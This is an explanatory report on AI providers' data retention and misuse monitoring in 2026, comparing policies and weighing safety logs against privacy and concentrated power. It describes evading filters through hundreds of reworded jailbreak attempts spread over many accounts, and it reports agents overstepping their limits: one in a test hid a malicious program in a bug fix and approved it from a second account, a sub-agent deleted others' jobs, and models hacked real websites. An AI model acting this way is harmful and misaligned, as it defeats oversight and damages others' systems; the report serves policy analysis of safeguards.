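# What AI providers can see of their customers' queries: a safeguard against misuse and a source of power

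## What a model provider can see and what it keeps

Frontier AI models, those among the most capable of their day, run in data centres that few customers could afford to build, and the leading American companies do not give out copies of their best models. Customers therefore send text, files and images over the internet and receive the model's reply the same way. The provider is the company that runs the model and answers the request. It may be the model's developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or a cloud platform that resells other companies' models, such as Amazon Bedrock. The content of a request is everything that passes between the customer and the model. Its metadata is information about the request, such as the account, the time, the network address and the length of the text.

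A provider that can read content can look for people who use the model to plan break-ins or build weapons. The same access lets the company, its staff, anyone who breaks into its systems and any court with power over it see what customers are working on. How much they can see depends on the product, the contract and the model, and the rules changed several times during 2026.

### The path of a request

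When an insurer's software uses a model to assess a claim, for example, it sends the adjuster's question along with standing instructions, the claimant's medical file and, usually, the earlier conversation, because the model itself carries nothing over from one request to the next. A request late in a long task can therefore contain most of the information used in it.

Encryption protects customers' queries from outsiders but not from the provider, whose systems must decrypt them in order to answer. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company encrypts data in transit with TLS 1.2 or higher, the ordinary protocol of secure websites, and stored data with the AES-256 standard. For requests to its American and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses a contractor, the network company Cloudflare, so that decryption happens inside the region.

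An automated check called a real-time classifier then scores each request or reply as it passes and can block it. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing checks for its most privacy-conscious customers assess each interaction separately. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, has preserved a clause in which OpenAI reserves the right to run any business data through classifiers, "including to better understand how our services are used". The clause classes the results as metadata, so a provider could delete the insurer's text and keep a label on it.

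Services differ in what they keep after the model replies. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs and application state. The logs, which it uses to enforce its rules, can hold prompts, replies and classifier results for up to 30 days. Application state is the data a feature needs to work. For example, the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers, stores replies for at least 30 days by default, and OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire.

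Providers also keep the model's intermediate calculations on a text, a practice called caching, so that they can answer a second question about the same file faster. OpenAI may hold these calculations in encrypted form for up to 24 hours. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that, on supported models, Google writes them to durable storage for up to 24 hours when memory runs short, unless the customer switches this off.

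Each company restricts who may open stored logs. According to ConductAtlas's summary of OpenAI's terms, only a narrow set of authorised employees may open business conversations, and only for specific reasons. Google's *Abuse monitoring* allows authorised employees to assess content that has been automatically flagged as possible misuse, using an internal review system. Anthropic lets a small group of approved reviewers open logs from its most capable models, for example after a flag, and keeps a record of every access, which the reviewers cannot alter, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The companies apply these controls to themselves, and a customer can see them working only if the provider shares its access records, which Anthropic offers to eligible organisations.

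### Why the model needs readable text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition to predict the next token. Ordinary encryption scrambles the numbers, which would make the results of this arithmetic meaningless, so the text has to be readable in the machine's memory while the model produces its answer, even if none of it is saved to disk. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) states that the provider "has direct access to the inference input", where inference means running a trained model.

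Fully homomorphic encryption lets a provider process a query without being able to read it. The provider's computer adds and multiplies scrambled numbers, and the result is correct once the customer unscrambles it. But *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a comparison of eight techniques for hiding data in requests to language models, reports that running a full model this way is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than running it normally. At that rate, a five-second answer would take between 14 hours and almost six days.

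Methods that need less computation leak information about the query. A customer can run the first layers of an open model on its own machine and send only the intermediate numbers, but researchers can sometimes reconstruct the text from them. Another method splits the input among several servers so that each share is meaningless on its own, but it relies on the servers never pooling their shares. In the *LLM-Redactor* demonstration, this method protected only the first layer, and the rest of the model ran on readable data.

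Confidential computing is closer to everyday use. The processor isolates a region of memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it, and a procedure called remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that such tools can give strong guarantees about who reads data and still support safety checks. The program in the isolated region can still read the customer's text, so the guarantee depends on what that program does. Without such hardware, the customer has to trust the provider's promise not to look.

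### Three kinds of visibility

Real-time checking examines one request at a time. It can stop a direct question about making a nerve agent, but it cannot connect an innocuous question on Monday with another on Thursday, because the classifier no longer has Monday's question to compare.

Stored logs provide that memory. They let a provider run cross-request monitoring, the automated analysis of many requests together, to find patterns that no single request shows. The provider can also look through a named customer's requests weeks later, for a reason nobody had in mind when the customer sent them. Both the safety value of logs and most of the worry about them come from this ability to search past requests.

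Aggregate statistics describe customers as a group. Anthropic's *Commercial Customers* lists a help article on Clio, the company's system for analysing usage patterns. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company may also anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics where the contract permits, and keep the result for longer than usual. For one class of its own models, Google turns logs into "anonymized shingles" (in computing, shingles are short overlapping runs of text) and analyses usage patterns in them, solely for safety and compliance. Such analysis should not expose an individual claimant's illness, but it could show that insurers have started using the model to process claims, which would be useful to a company deciding which products to build.

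### The default rules in late 2026

Zero data retention (ZDR) is an arrangement under which the provider does not store content after answering a request, subject to stated exceptions. A customer who buys directly from the provider normally has to apply for it. On Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, no content is stored for many models, whatever the customer's setting. According to AWS's *Data retention*, which sets out these rules, a request to a model that requires storage fails unless the customer has agreed to storage. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the edition for its European cloud, lists the models whose traffic AWS keeps.

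Anthropic's statements do not quite match. In June 2026 it told API customers (those whose software calls the model directly) that it deleted their content within 30 days. By late November, Anthropic's *API and data retention* described content as "not retained by default", except for Covered Models, its term for models capable enough to be subject to special retention rules. The table gives both versions.

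| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Google Gemini API | Google Cloud | AWS (Bedrock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | 6 Nov 2026 | 25 Nov 2026; periods for flagged content, 8 June 2026 | Feb 2026 | 23 Nov 2026; ZDR, 29 Nov 2026 | 23 Nov 2026; flagged traffic, 17 Oct 2026; training, April 2026 |
| Usual window | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (June) or none (November); 30 days for Covered Models | 55 days | None unless flagged, for most Google models; up to 30 days for designated Anthropic and OpenAI models | None for many models; up to 30 days for Claude Fable |
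| Longer or special storage | If law requires, or to prevent harm | Flagged content 2 years, its scores 7 years; longer if law requires | No longer period stated | Flagged prompts to most Google models, up to 90 days | Flagged traffic to most OpenAI models, up to 30 days |
| Human review | Authorised employees | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag (Covered Models) | Authorised employees, after a flag | Authorised employees, after a flag; for Google's own models, negotiated contracts are exempt by default | AWS staff, for Claude Fable; not the model's maker |
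| Training | Only if the customer opts in | Only with permission | Abuse logs, no; other data if the customer shares it | Only with permission | No |
| ZDR | On approval | On approval; for Covered Models only if Anthropic authorises it | On approval | Available if the customer changes certain settings; on approval for OpenAI models | Built in for many models; on approval for the rest |

A legal hold, which is a duty to preserve data for a court or an investigation, can override a deletion date.

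Large customers get better terms than small ones. Google logs the prompts of customers on its standard online terms but exempts firms with a negotiated master agreement. Small developers can struggle even to find the form for requesting zero data retention. In the forum thread *How to request Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for a Gemini Developer API*, one paying customer asked whether the option existed outside Google's cloud platform. According to the Google documentation the customer quoted, the company will clear all content and identifying metadata before logging for approved projects.

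Customer-managed keys, encryption keys that the customer controls and can withdraw, also offer only limited protection. Google does not use them for its abuse monitoring logs, so those logs would stay readable even if the insurer withdrew its key.

### Consumer accounts, business accounts and cloud resale

The table covers software that calls a model directly. Chat products keep conversations because users expect to find them again. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes deleted chats on its consumer plans from its storage within 30 days, and users can choose to let it use their chats to improve its models. OpenAI has never offered ZDR on ChatGPT's consumer tiers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

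OpenAI does not train on chats from business accounts by default, but it saves them until the user deletes them. The owner of an Enterprise workspace can set a retention limit of 90 days or more. Anthropic likewise excludes its Teams and Enterprise chat interfaces from ZDR. So an insurer may have ZDR for its claims software but lose that protection for a file when an adjuster pastes it into a chat window.

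How a provider may use queries can also depend on whether the customer pays. Google may use what developers send through the free version of its Gemini API to improve its products, although its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* extend the paid terms on data use to everyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Under the "Contributor Tier" in Google's *Data logging and sharing*, developers pay up to 50% less on selected models if they let Google use their data to improve products and develop models.

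When a firm buys through a cloud platform, the platform usually holds the logs. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs each maker's models in accounts that the maker cannot enter. In June 2026, however, customers could use Anthropic's new models on Bedrock only if they agreed to send prompts and replies to Anthropic, which no earlier Bedrock model had required, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By November AWS described the data-sharing setting as a legacy one that shares nothing, and AWS's own staff did any reviewing.

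The arrangement on Google Cloud is less clear. Google tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5, while Anthropic says that the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Both could be true if Anthropic's software inspects the logs within that environment, but neither company says so explicitly. The company that sells the service also isn't always the one that handles the retained data. Amazon also sells a product called Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic handles the retained data itself.

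### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention (ZDR) limits what a provider stores after it replies, but the provider's software can still read the request. Anthropic's real-time classifiers run on all traffic, including ZDR traffic, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, and Anthropic keeps the classifier results. Google still records metadata (token counts and response times) under ZDR for OpenAI models on its cloud.

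Providers that offer zero data retention (ZDR) make different promises about flagged text. Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, even under ZDR. OpenAI promises that its staff will have no customer content to review, except images that may show child sexual abuse. American law requires providers to report such material, so OpenAI keeps suspect images for a person to check. For an insurer worried that a medical file might be flagged by mistake, Anthropic's exception is much wider.

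Some features store data by design, and a customer with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement can use them without noticing that ZDR doesn't cover them. Anthropic's interface does not block ZDR customers from using batch processing, which holds data for 29 days, or file storage, which keeps files until they are deleted or reach a set expiry. When a Google customer lets the model use Google Maps, Google stores the prompts and output involved for 30 days, and the customer cannot turn this off.

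Providers can also withdraw zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI reserves the right to end ZDR for a particular customer and model, on written notice, where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risk. It may then retain flagged content and have people read it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of storage for its Covered Models, with a temporary ZDR option for eligible businesses.

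### The question in dispute

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on storage because ZDR removes the logs needed to monitor across requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's 30-day rule with OpenAI's plan for software that examines logs under the customer's control and reports only a warning signal. Anthropic is also introducing a customer-hosted option. Both companies accept that some misuse shows up only across many requests, and that detecting it requires examining a record of them. They and their critics disagree over who should hold that record, who may read it, and whether the provider, the customer or the law should set the rules.

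## The case for provider-held logs

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said it would keep every prompt and reply on both models for 30 days and search them for misuse, wherever customers bought access. Its help article *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets out these terms and extends them to future models of similar capability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in hacking and biology. Fable 5 is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5.

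The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored, but it affected organisations that had arranged for zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic withdrew ZDR from any workspace (a section of a customer's account with its own settings) that could access the new models. A bank with a ZDR agreement could keep it for older models, but had to allow storage in at least one workspace to use the new ones. Anthropic has since applied the same terms to two more pairs of models, which it designated in August and November.

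Anthropic argues that a model much better at finding flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, so a campaign that gets past the filters can do more damage than it could have with an earlier model. The company calls its approach conservative and also argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests.

### Five hundred attempts at one question

The simplest such attack is to keep trying. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and real-time classifiers block more of them, but neither defence works every time. Getting past these defences is called jailbreaking. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work.

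Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting the forbidden answer. It then fails 99.5% of the time, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that 500 in a row all fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 500 times:

0.995^500 ≈ 0.08

If each attempt to get past the developer's filters succeeds 0.5% of the time, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and reaches even odds after 139. Attackers can offset better filters by making more attempts. If the developer makes the filters ten times as reliable, so that each attempt succeeds 0.05% of the time, the chance over 500 attempts drops to 22%. But it rises to about 92% again over 5,000 attempts, which a script can send almost as easily as 500.

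Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next. Suppose rewording never worked for half of all forbidden questions and worked 1% of the time for the other half. The average success rate would still be 0.5%, but the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts at a question would be about 50%, which is still far too high for instructions on building a weapon.

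A check that keeps no record of past requests cannot detect any of this. It scores the 400th attempt as if it were the first, even if it blocked the previous 399. The attempt that works is, by definition, one that the check let through. The provider could make the check stricter, but it would then block more honest customers too.

If the provider stores recent requests, software can compare them, and very few ordinary customers reword a refused question hundreds of times. If the provider suspends an account after 20 near-identical refusals, the attacker's chance of success within those 20 attempts is 9.5%, down from 92% without the limit, even though the filter is no better. This assumes that the comparison runs as the requests arrive. An overnight search would find the series only after the answer had gone out, though the provider could still close the account and learn what had leaked.

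To recognise 20 requests as one question reworded, software has to compare their wording, or at least a fingerprint derived from it. A sceptic could reply that a running count of refusals is enough, and Anthropic already keeps classifier results for ZDR customers. A count would catch the crudest series of attempts, but it would also flag a hospital laboratory whose legitimate questions about pathogens are repeatedly refused. It would miss an attacker who mostly received vague, harmless answers instead of refusals.

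### Many accounts, and other people's accounts

An attacker limited to 20 attempts per account can still make 500 by opening 25 accounts, and no single account looks unusual. The provider can connect the accounts only by comparing them. If the attacker was careless, it can use payment details and network addresses. Otherwise, it has to compare the queries.

Larger operations may never send a forbidden request. Anthropic names state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as campaigns that its classifiers can detect only across many requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters a similar example, which Axios published. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator might ask either question in the course of normal work. OpenAI rejects Anthropic's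 conclusion about storage, so its agreement that some misuse is hard to see in a single conversation makes that claim somewhat more credible.

An attacker's skill also used to help investigators work out who was behind an operation. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic argues that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign, because AI has improved the work of weak attackers along with strong ones. If investigators cannot judge an attacker by the quality of a single step, they have more reason to look at the sequence of steps.

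Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the dangers its models pose, also argues that provider-held logs can help protect customers. A business's software identifies itself to the provider with an API key, a secret string of characters. Anyone who steals the key can send requests in the customer's name and use the model against that customer's systems, staff or clients. Anthropic says it has seen such attacks and caught several only by looking across many requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. The blogger finds this argument better grounded than the general one about campaigns, and compares it to the ordinary case for keeping logs in any security programme.

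Stolen keys also make it less safe for a provider to exempt customers it trusts. Anthropic may know that a bank is honest, but a thief with the bank's key would get the same exemption. The bank could itself watch for theft, and metadata alone would show a sudden change in the volume, timing or origin of requests. A thief who imitated the bank's normal traffic would be harder to spot without the text of the requests.

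### Correcting mistakes

Automated filters also flag legitimate users. For example, a consultant whom a company has hired to test its defences will send requests that look like an attack. Anthropic's launch announcement, as quoted in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, mentioned reducing such false positives among the uses of stored data. A reviewer who can read the surrounding requests can see that the consultant is working from an agreed list of the client's own machines, clear the account and adjust the filter. If the provider has kept only a score, the consultant has to prove in some other way that the work is authorised.

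Providers can also use logs to find out when a filter has failed to run. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not block anything in the traffic of its human feedback contractors, who rate and compare model replies. According to ai.rud.is, the gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, and the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of their results. Anthropic later used a newer model to check the transcripts it had kept. Excluding authorised attempts to break the safeguards, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them.

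This is the best evidence for keeping text as well as scores, since there were no scores to consult. It fits the June rule less well, because the fault lasted eleven months and a company that deleted everything after 30 days could have checked only the last month.

### Agents on long tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The agent itself may be the threat, even when no malicious customer is involved. Anthropic lists destructive agents among its reasons in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, its fullest later statement on the subject.

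In one test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave models internet access and removed their normal safeguards. One agent registered accounts, offered an open-source project a real bug fix with a malicious program hidden inside it, and used a second account to approve the change. Most of those steps would look ordinary in isolation, which makes such an attack hard to detect.

The argument for logs is weaker for agents in one respect, because each request an agent sends usually includes the earlier conversation, so a real-time classifier may be able to examine much of a long task at once. The classifier sees less when an agent divides the work among sub-agents, each with its own conversation. An agent at Anthropic did this on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted many jobs that weren't its own. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete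 only its own jobs but cannot confirm this, because the company's monitoring did not cover those agents and left no record.

Logs also help only once somebody examines them. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, in one set of Anthropic's own tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old transcripts on a large scale. The stored logs made that review possible.

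### The promised controls

Anthropic offers customers several safeguards in return for storing their conversations for 30 days. Automated systems assess the conversations first, and by default no Anthropic staff can read them. Reviewers must be approved, and a tamper-proof log records access. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys. Anthropic has also published a white paper on the design, the threats to the stored data and the controls against them.

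Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. According to the announcement quoted in lebovic's thread, Anthropic will not use the data to train new Claude models or "for any non-safety-related purpose".

These promises are more specific than most in the industry, though some of the wording is loose. In its announcement, Anthropic promised deletion "in almost all cases", and its page on Covered Models calls 30 days a minimum. Anthropic names the exceptions, so one commenter in the thread went too far in concluding that the company could keep data for as long as it liked. But Anthropic also decides what its software flags, and it can hold flagged text for up to two years, as CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* points out. The promise on training covers new Claude models and would let Anthropic train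 its safety classifiers, which people who want fewer false flags might welcome.

The access log helps protect customers from employees who might read their queries out of curiosity. It offers much less protection if the company's management widens the permitted purposes, because reviewers would then be authorized to read the queries. Customers would have to rely on their contracts and any protection the law provides.

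### What the admission of business risk shows

In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests.

The admission is some evidence of good faith. A company looking for the easiest sale would not have antagonized its most privacy-conscious customers, who include banks and hospitals. Anthropic probably did not want the text mainly for training either, since it risked losing those customers' business and promised not to train on the text.

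The passage is weaker evidence than it first appears. The rule was already two months old, so Anthropic had seen some of the customer displeasure it was predicting. The passage also comes from a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier company. As thezvi notes, Anthropic argues there that its good example helps to offset the harm of advancing AI capabilities, and presenting the rule as a sacrifice supports that argument. The remark about competitors could also serve as an invitation to them, or to regulators, to remove the disadvantage.

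Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these logs, even if it never trains on them. Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting its replies in bulk and training their own model on them. The *Risk Report* counts a distillation attack as successful only if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, among other conditions, and collection on that scale forms a pattern across requests. Anthropic treats distillation as a safety problem because the copy may have the original's dangerous skills without its safeguards, but distillation also threatens its revenue. Searching logs for it would serve both purposes, so we can't tell from the company's willingness to lose some customers how much each purpose mattered.

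Sincerity would not settle the matter anyway. Anthropic's staff may fully believe that the rule is essential and be wrong about it.

### Does the provider have to hold the log?

The arguments so far show that somebody should keep a record for some time and that software should search it, but they give much less reason for the provider to hold it. Under Anthropic's own terms, data retained on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud stays with the cloud platform. Anthropic later went further and planned to keep the 30-day requirement while letting businesses store the data in their own cloud infrastructure, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. It also offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable until that system was ready, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is "essential", at least for businesses it has vetted.

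Two of the arguments favour the provider. The first is that a customer who is the attacker cannot be trusted to keep the evidence, so a log under that customer's control needs protection against tampering. The second, which is a harder problem, is that an attacker can spread the work across 25 accounts and make only 20 unremarkable attempts from each. If each account's log were kept separate and only clear misuse were reported, none of these attempts would be reported. Detecting the attack requires combining weak signals from different accounts, and only the provider deals with all 25. It might be able to use fingerprints of the requests instead of the full text, but it would need them from every account, including the innocent ones. Even then, a provider sees only its own customers' requests, and an attacker can divide the work between Anthropic and OpenAI.

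The June rule does not cover Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were involved in the hacking cases in its September report, and ZDR remains available for them. Anthropic can answer that a missed attack would do the most harm with its stronger models, so it chose to burden customers only there. On that view, the rule is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and customers may reasonably judge differently.

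### Why 30 days?

Thirty days was already the usual window for business customers at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which may explain the number better than any study of how long attacks last. A longer window slows attackers down. In the earlier example, an attacker with one account knows that 20 similar refusals within the window will trigger suspension, and so stops at 19. If the provider keeps logs for one day, 500 attempts take about 26 days. They take about six months if it keeps logs for a week, and more than two years if it keeps them for 30 days.

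Keeping logs for a week seriously delays an attacker who uses one account, and keeping them for a month makes the attack impractical. An attacker who uses 27 accounts whose activity nobody connects finishes within a single retention window, whatever its length. Anthropic argues that meaningful help with biological weapons would require repeated interaction over weeks, which supports keeping logs for close to a month. Espionage can go on for much longer. To justify 30 days over seven, a provider would have to show how many of the campaigns it caught would have escaped a seven-day search.

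## The case against provider-held logs

A log kept long enough to expose a patient spy also holds a month of every other customer's work. Privacy campaigners objected to search engines' logs twenty years ago, and regulated businesses and writers on concentrated power now object to those at AI companies. These critics argue that the logs are unusually revealing and that nobody can say who will control them later, which would be a concern even if everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI were honest.

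### Intentions and unfinished work

Most business records describe things that have already happened, but people often send queries while they are still deciding what to do. An employee who asks a model for help with a resignation letter may never resign, and a company that asks for a list of takeover targets may never bid. The writer John Battelle called the world's search requests a "database of intentions" (Barbaro and Zeller, *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, The New York Times, 2006).

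Prompts reveal more than searches because the customer often sends the draft, the spreadsheet or the source code along with the question. Willing (2026) observes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that an agent working across a firm's customer service systems, financial applications and code may expose considerably more than a chatbot conversation.

### AOL's numbered users

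In August 2006 the internet company AOL published 21,011,340 search queries from 657,426 accounts, according to *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006), which the World Privacy Forum filed with the American consumer protection agency. AOL's research team released the data to help academics, and labelled each account with a number instead of a name.

Barbaro and Zeller soon identified No. 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision and for several people with the surname Arnold. She confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL had taken the file down by then, but copies were already circulating.

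The combination of Arnold's queries revealed her identity. According to MediaPost's *Search Snafu Triggers Complaint With FTC*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found more obvious clues in the same file: 175 searches that appeared to contain social security numbers, 8,457 with apparent phone numbers and 10,835 with apparent street addresses. These searches came from at most 1.2% of the accounts in the file. If AOL had deleted all these searches, the file would still have contained Arnold's town, neighbourhood and surname.

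An AI provider doesn't need to work out who sent the queries in its ordinary logs, since it knows which account sent each request. The AOL case is more relevant to data that a company keeps after removing the names. The danger comes from keeping the text of the queries with a label that links one person's queries together. Broad statistics, such as the share of customers who use a model for legal work, carry much less risk than AOL's file did.

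AOL also kept queries for longer than its stated retention period. A spokesman told the reporters that AOL kept each user's queries for one month, but the published file covered three months because it came from a separate system for internal researchers.

The queries were also misleading. Arnold often looked up medical conditions for worried friends, and a stranger who saw her searches for "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar" might have concluded that she was seriously ill. A reviewer at an AI company who sees a few flagged prompts could make the same kind of mistake, although one who can read the surrounding requests is less likely to.

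Geist (2006) concluded in *Why the AOL Search Fiasco Matters* that search companies should not keep such data for any significant period, because blunders, hackers and police requests all put it at risk. EFF asked for a 14-day limit (Search Engine Watch, *EFF Asks FTC To Limit How Long AOL Can Store Search Records*), which is less than half of Anthropic's window. Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had supported Google earlier that year when it fought a government demand for search data, but he told Barbaro and Zeller that Google had been wrong to save so much in the first place.

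### What a firm's staff reveal together

In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Dinneen and Vagle (2026) extend the argument from individuals to companies. They argue that if many employees of one firm use the same model, the provider could link their queries and learn much more about the firm than any single employee knows.

Suppose a manufacturer is planning to close a factory. A lawyer asks the model about notice periods for redundancies, an accountant asks it to value the site, and an engineer asks how to move the heavy machines. The engineer may believe the machines are going away for an upgrade. Firms often divide sensitive knowledge so that a leak from one department reveals only part of the plan. Someone who could search all three employees' prompts would have the whole plan.

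Cross-request monitoring is designed to connect scattered requests, and software that can link an attacker's 25 accounts could link 25 colleagues with little change. The provider would have to search for such links deliberately. Its rules may forbid that, but nothing else would prevent it.

Dinneen and Vagle concede that some of a firm's most valuable knowledge may be tacit, meaning skill and judgement that a provider could not piece together from prompts. That limits how well a provider could copy the firm's business, but it does little to protect the firm's plans, because people write down details such as a factory closure, a bid price or a legal strategy when they ask an AI for help.

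### A few companies with a view of everyone

According to Dinneen and Vagle, a handful of leading labs serve millions of businesses across many sectors. One provider may therefore hold the prompts of two rival drug makers, the lawyers on both sides of their patent dispute and the agency that regulates them. A law firm or consultancy with these clients would have to turn some away or keep the teams serving them strictly apart. An AI provider cannot separate its customers as strictly and still catch attacks spread over many accounts, because it catches them by comparing accounts.

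The commercial worry is that a provider will use what it learns to compete with its customers. The broader, political worry is that knowing what other people plan to do is a source of power, even if nobody sells the information. Officials drafting rules for AI companies and journalists investigating those companies may well use one of the companies' models for the work. If the head of a lab, or a faction within it, wanted to gain power illegitimately, they could learn from the logs who was preparing to resist and how, and the people in the logs would have no way of knowing that anyone had looked. This argument is about what the logs would make possible, not how likely such an attempt is.

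Dinneen and Vagle cite Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company, among the executives warning that power is concentrating in a few labs. Both men run companies that sell their own AI products, so they have commercial reasons to encourage this worry.

*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), from the research firm Forrester, notes that Anthropic's 30-day window lines up with a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and calls safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts". The link is weak, because the order, as the report describes it, concerns access to models before release rather than to customers' prompts, and 30 days was already a common retention period. A government that wanted the prompts would more likely use a warrant or a court order.

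### Promises that the provider can change

Anthropic's June rule is the critics' best example because, as Forrester's analysts pointed out, it overrode zero-retention agreements that businesses had already negotiated. Anthropic also decides which future models the rule will cover, and its stated test, a "substantial step up" in capability that creates elevated risk, gives it wide discretion.

A customer can refuse and stay with older models. Dinneen and Vagle doubt this is much of a choice if the customer's competitors use better ones. They add that providers typically keep the right to change their terms without the customer's agreement, and can easily reset them with each new release.

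The wording of the promises also leaves gaps. OpenAI promises not to use customers' content to "develop or improve the Services" unless they agree, and Anthropic promises not to train models on it. Dinneen and Vagle point out that neither agreement defines "develop", "improve" or "train". A provider might argue that it can still use prompts to build tests for its models or to decide which model should handle which request. It might also use data derived from prompts, such as categories of use, arguing that this is no longer the customer's content. Customers would struggle to find out if a provider broke its promise, because only the provider knows what goes into training.

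*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that hospitals, banks and law firms have good reason to distinguish a promise not to train on their data from a promise not to store it at all. The first depends on the company's continued good behaviour, while the second is much harder to undo, because a provider that stored nothing last month can't search last month's prompts, even under new management.

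In fairness to Anthropic, it announced the change openly and applied it only to new models. Deletion after 30 days also limits the damage if Anthropic later relaxes its rules, because it could apply the new rules only to the past month's prompts and to flagged material, not to several years of a customer's work. The argument that Anthropic could revoke its promises is therefore strongest for future prompts and for customers who can't easily leave.

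### Do people hold back when they feel watched?

Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" for when people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences of being seen doing it. Researchers had an unusual chance to measure this effect in June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed PRISM, a US government online surveillance programme. If people feared that the government was watching, we would expect them to have looked up fewer sensitive topics from that month on.

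The economist Catherine Tucker and the campaigner Alex Marthews tracked weekly Google search levels for 282 terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Independent raters judged whether each term might get a person into trouble with the government or with a friend. American searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 5%. In the other countries, people also searched less for personal topics such as "eating disorder". Wittes (2014) published Tucker's account of the work in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*.

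Tucker had expected no effect, which makes the result a little more persuasive. But Google's figures are a scaled index drawn from a sample of searches, so the pair couldn't count searches directly. They also couldn't tell whether people abroad had stopped looking or had switched to another search engine.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used Wikipedia, which publishes actual page views. He took 48 articles matching terms that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", and followed them for 32 months, from January 2012 to August 2014. They drew 81 million views in that time. He fitted this equation to the monthly totals:

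views = a + b × (month number) + c × (0 before the revelations, 1 after) + d × (months since the revelations) + error

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the existing trend, *c* is the sudden change in June 2013, and *d* is any change in the trend afterwards. Penney ran the analysis with and without the Hamas article, because its readership rose sharply during two wars in Gaza, and then ran it on English Wikipedia as a whole.

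| | Immediate drop | Monthly trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 articles | 995,085 views (34%) | Slightly upward, as before |
| 47 articles, without Hamas | 693,617 views (24%) | Down by 26,092 views |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Up by about 114 million views |

More than half of the 24% drop could therefore reflect a general fall in Wikipedia's traffic. Penney subtracts the 15% and gets roughly 10%, which is still twice the fall in Google searches. He had no true control group, because the news reached everyone at once, though he compared the articles with others on related security topics. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism that spring, which would make June's fall look larger than it was.

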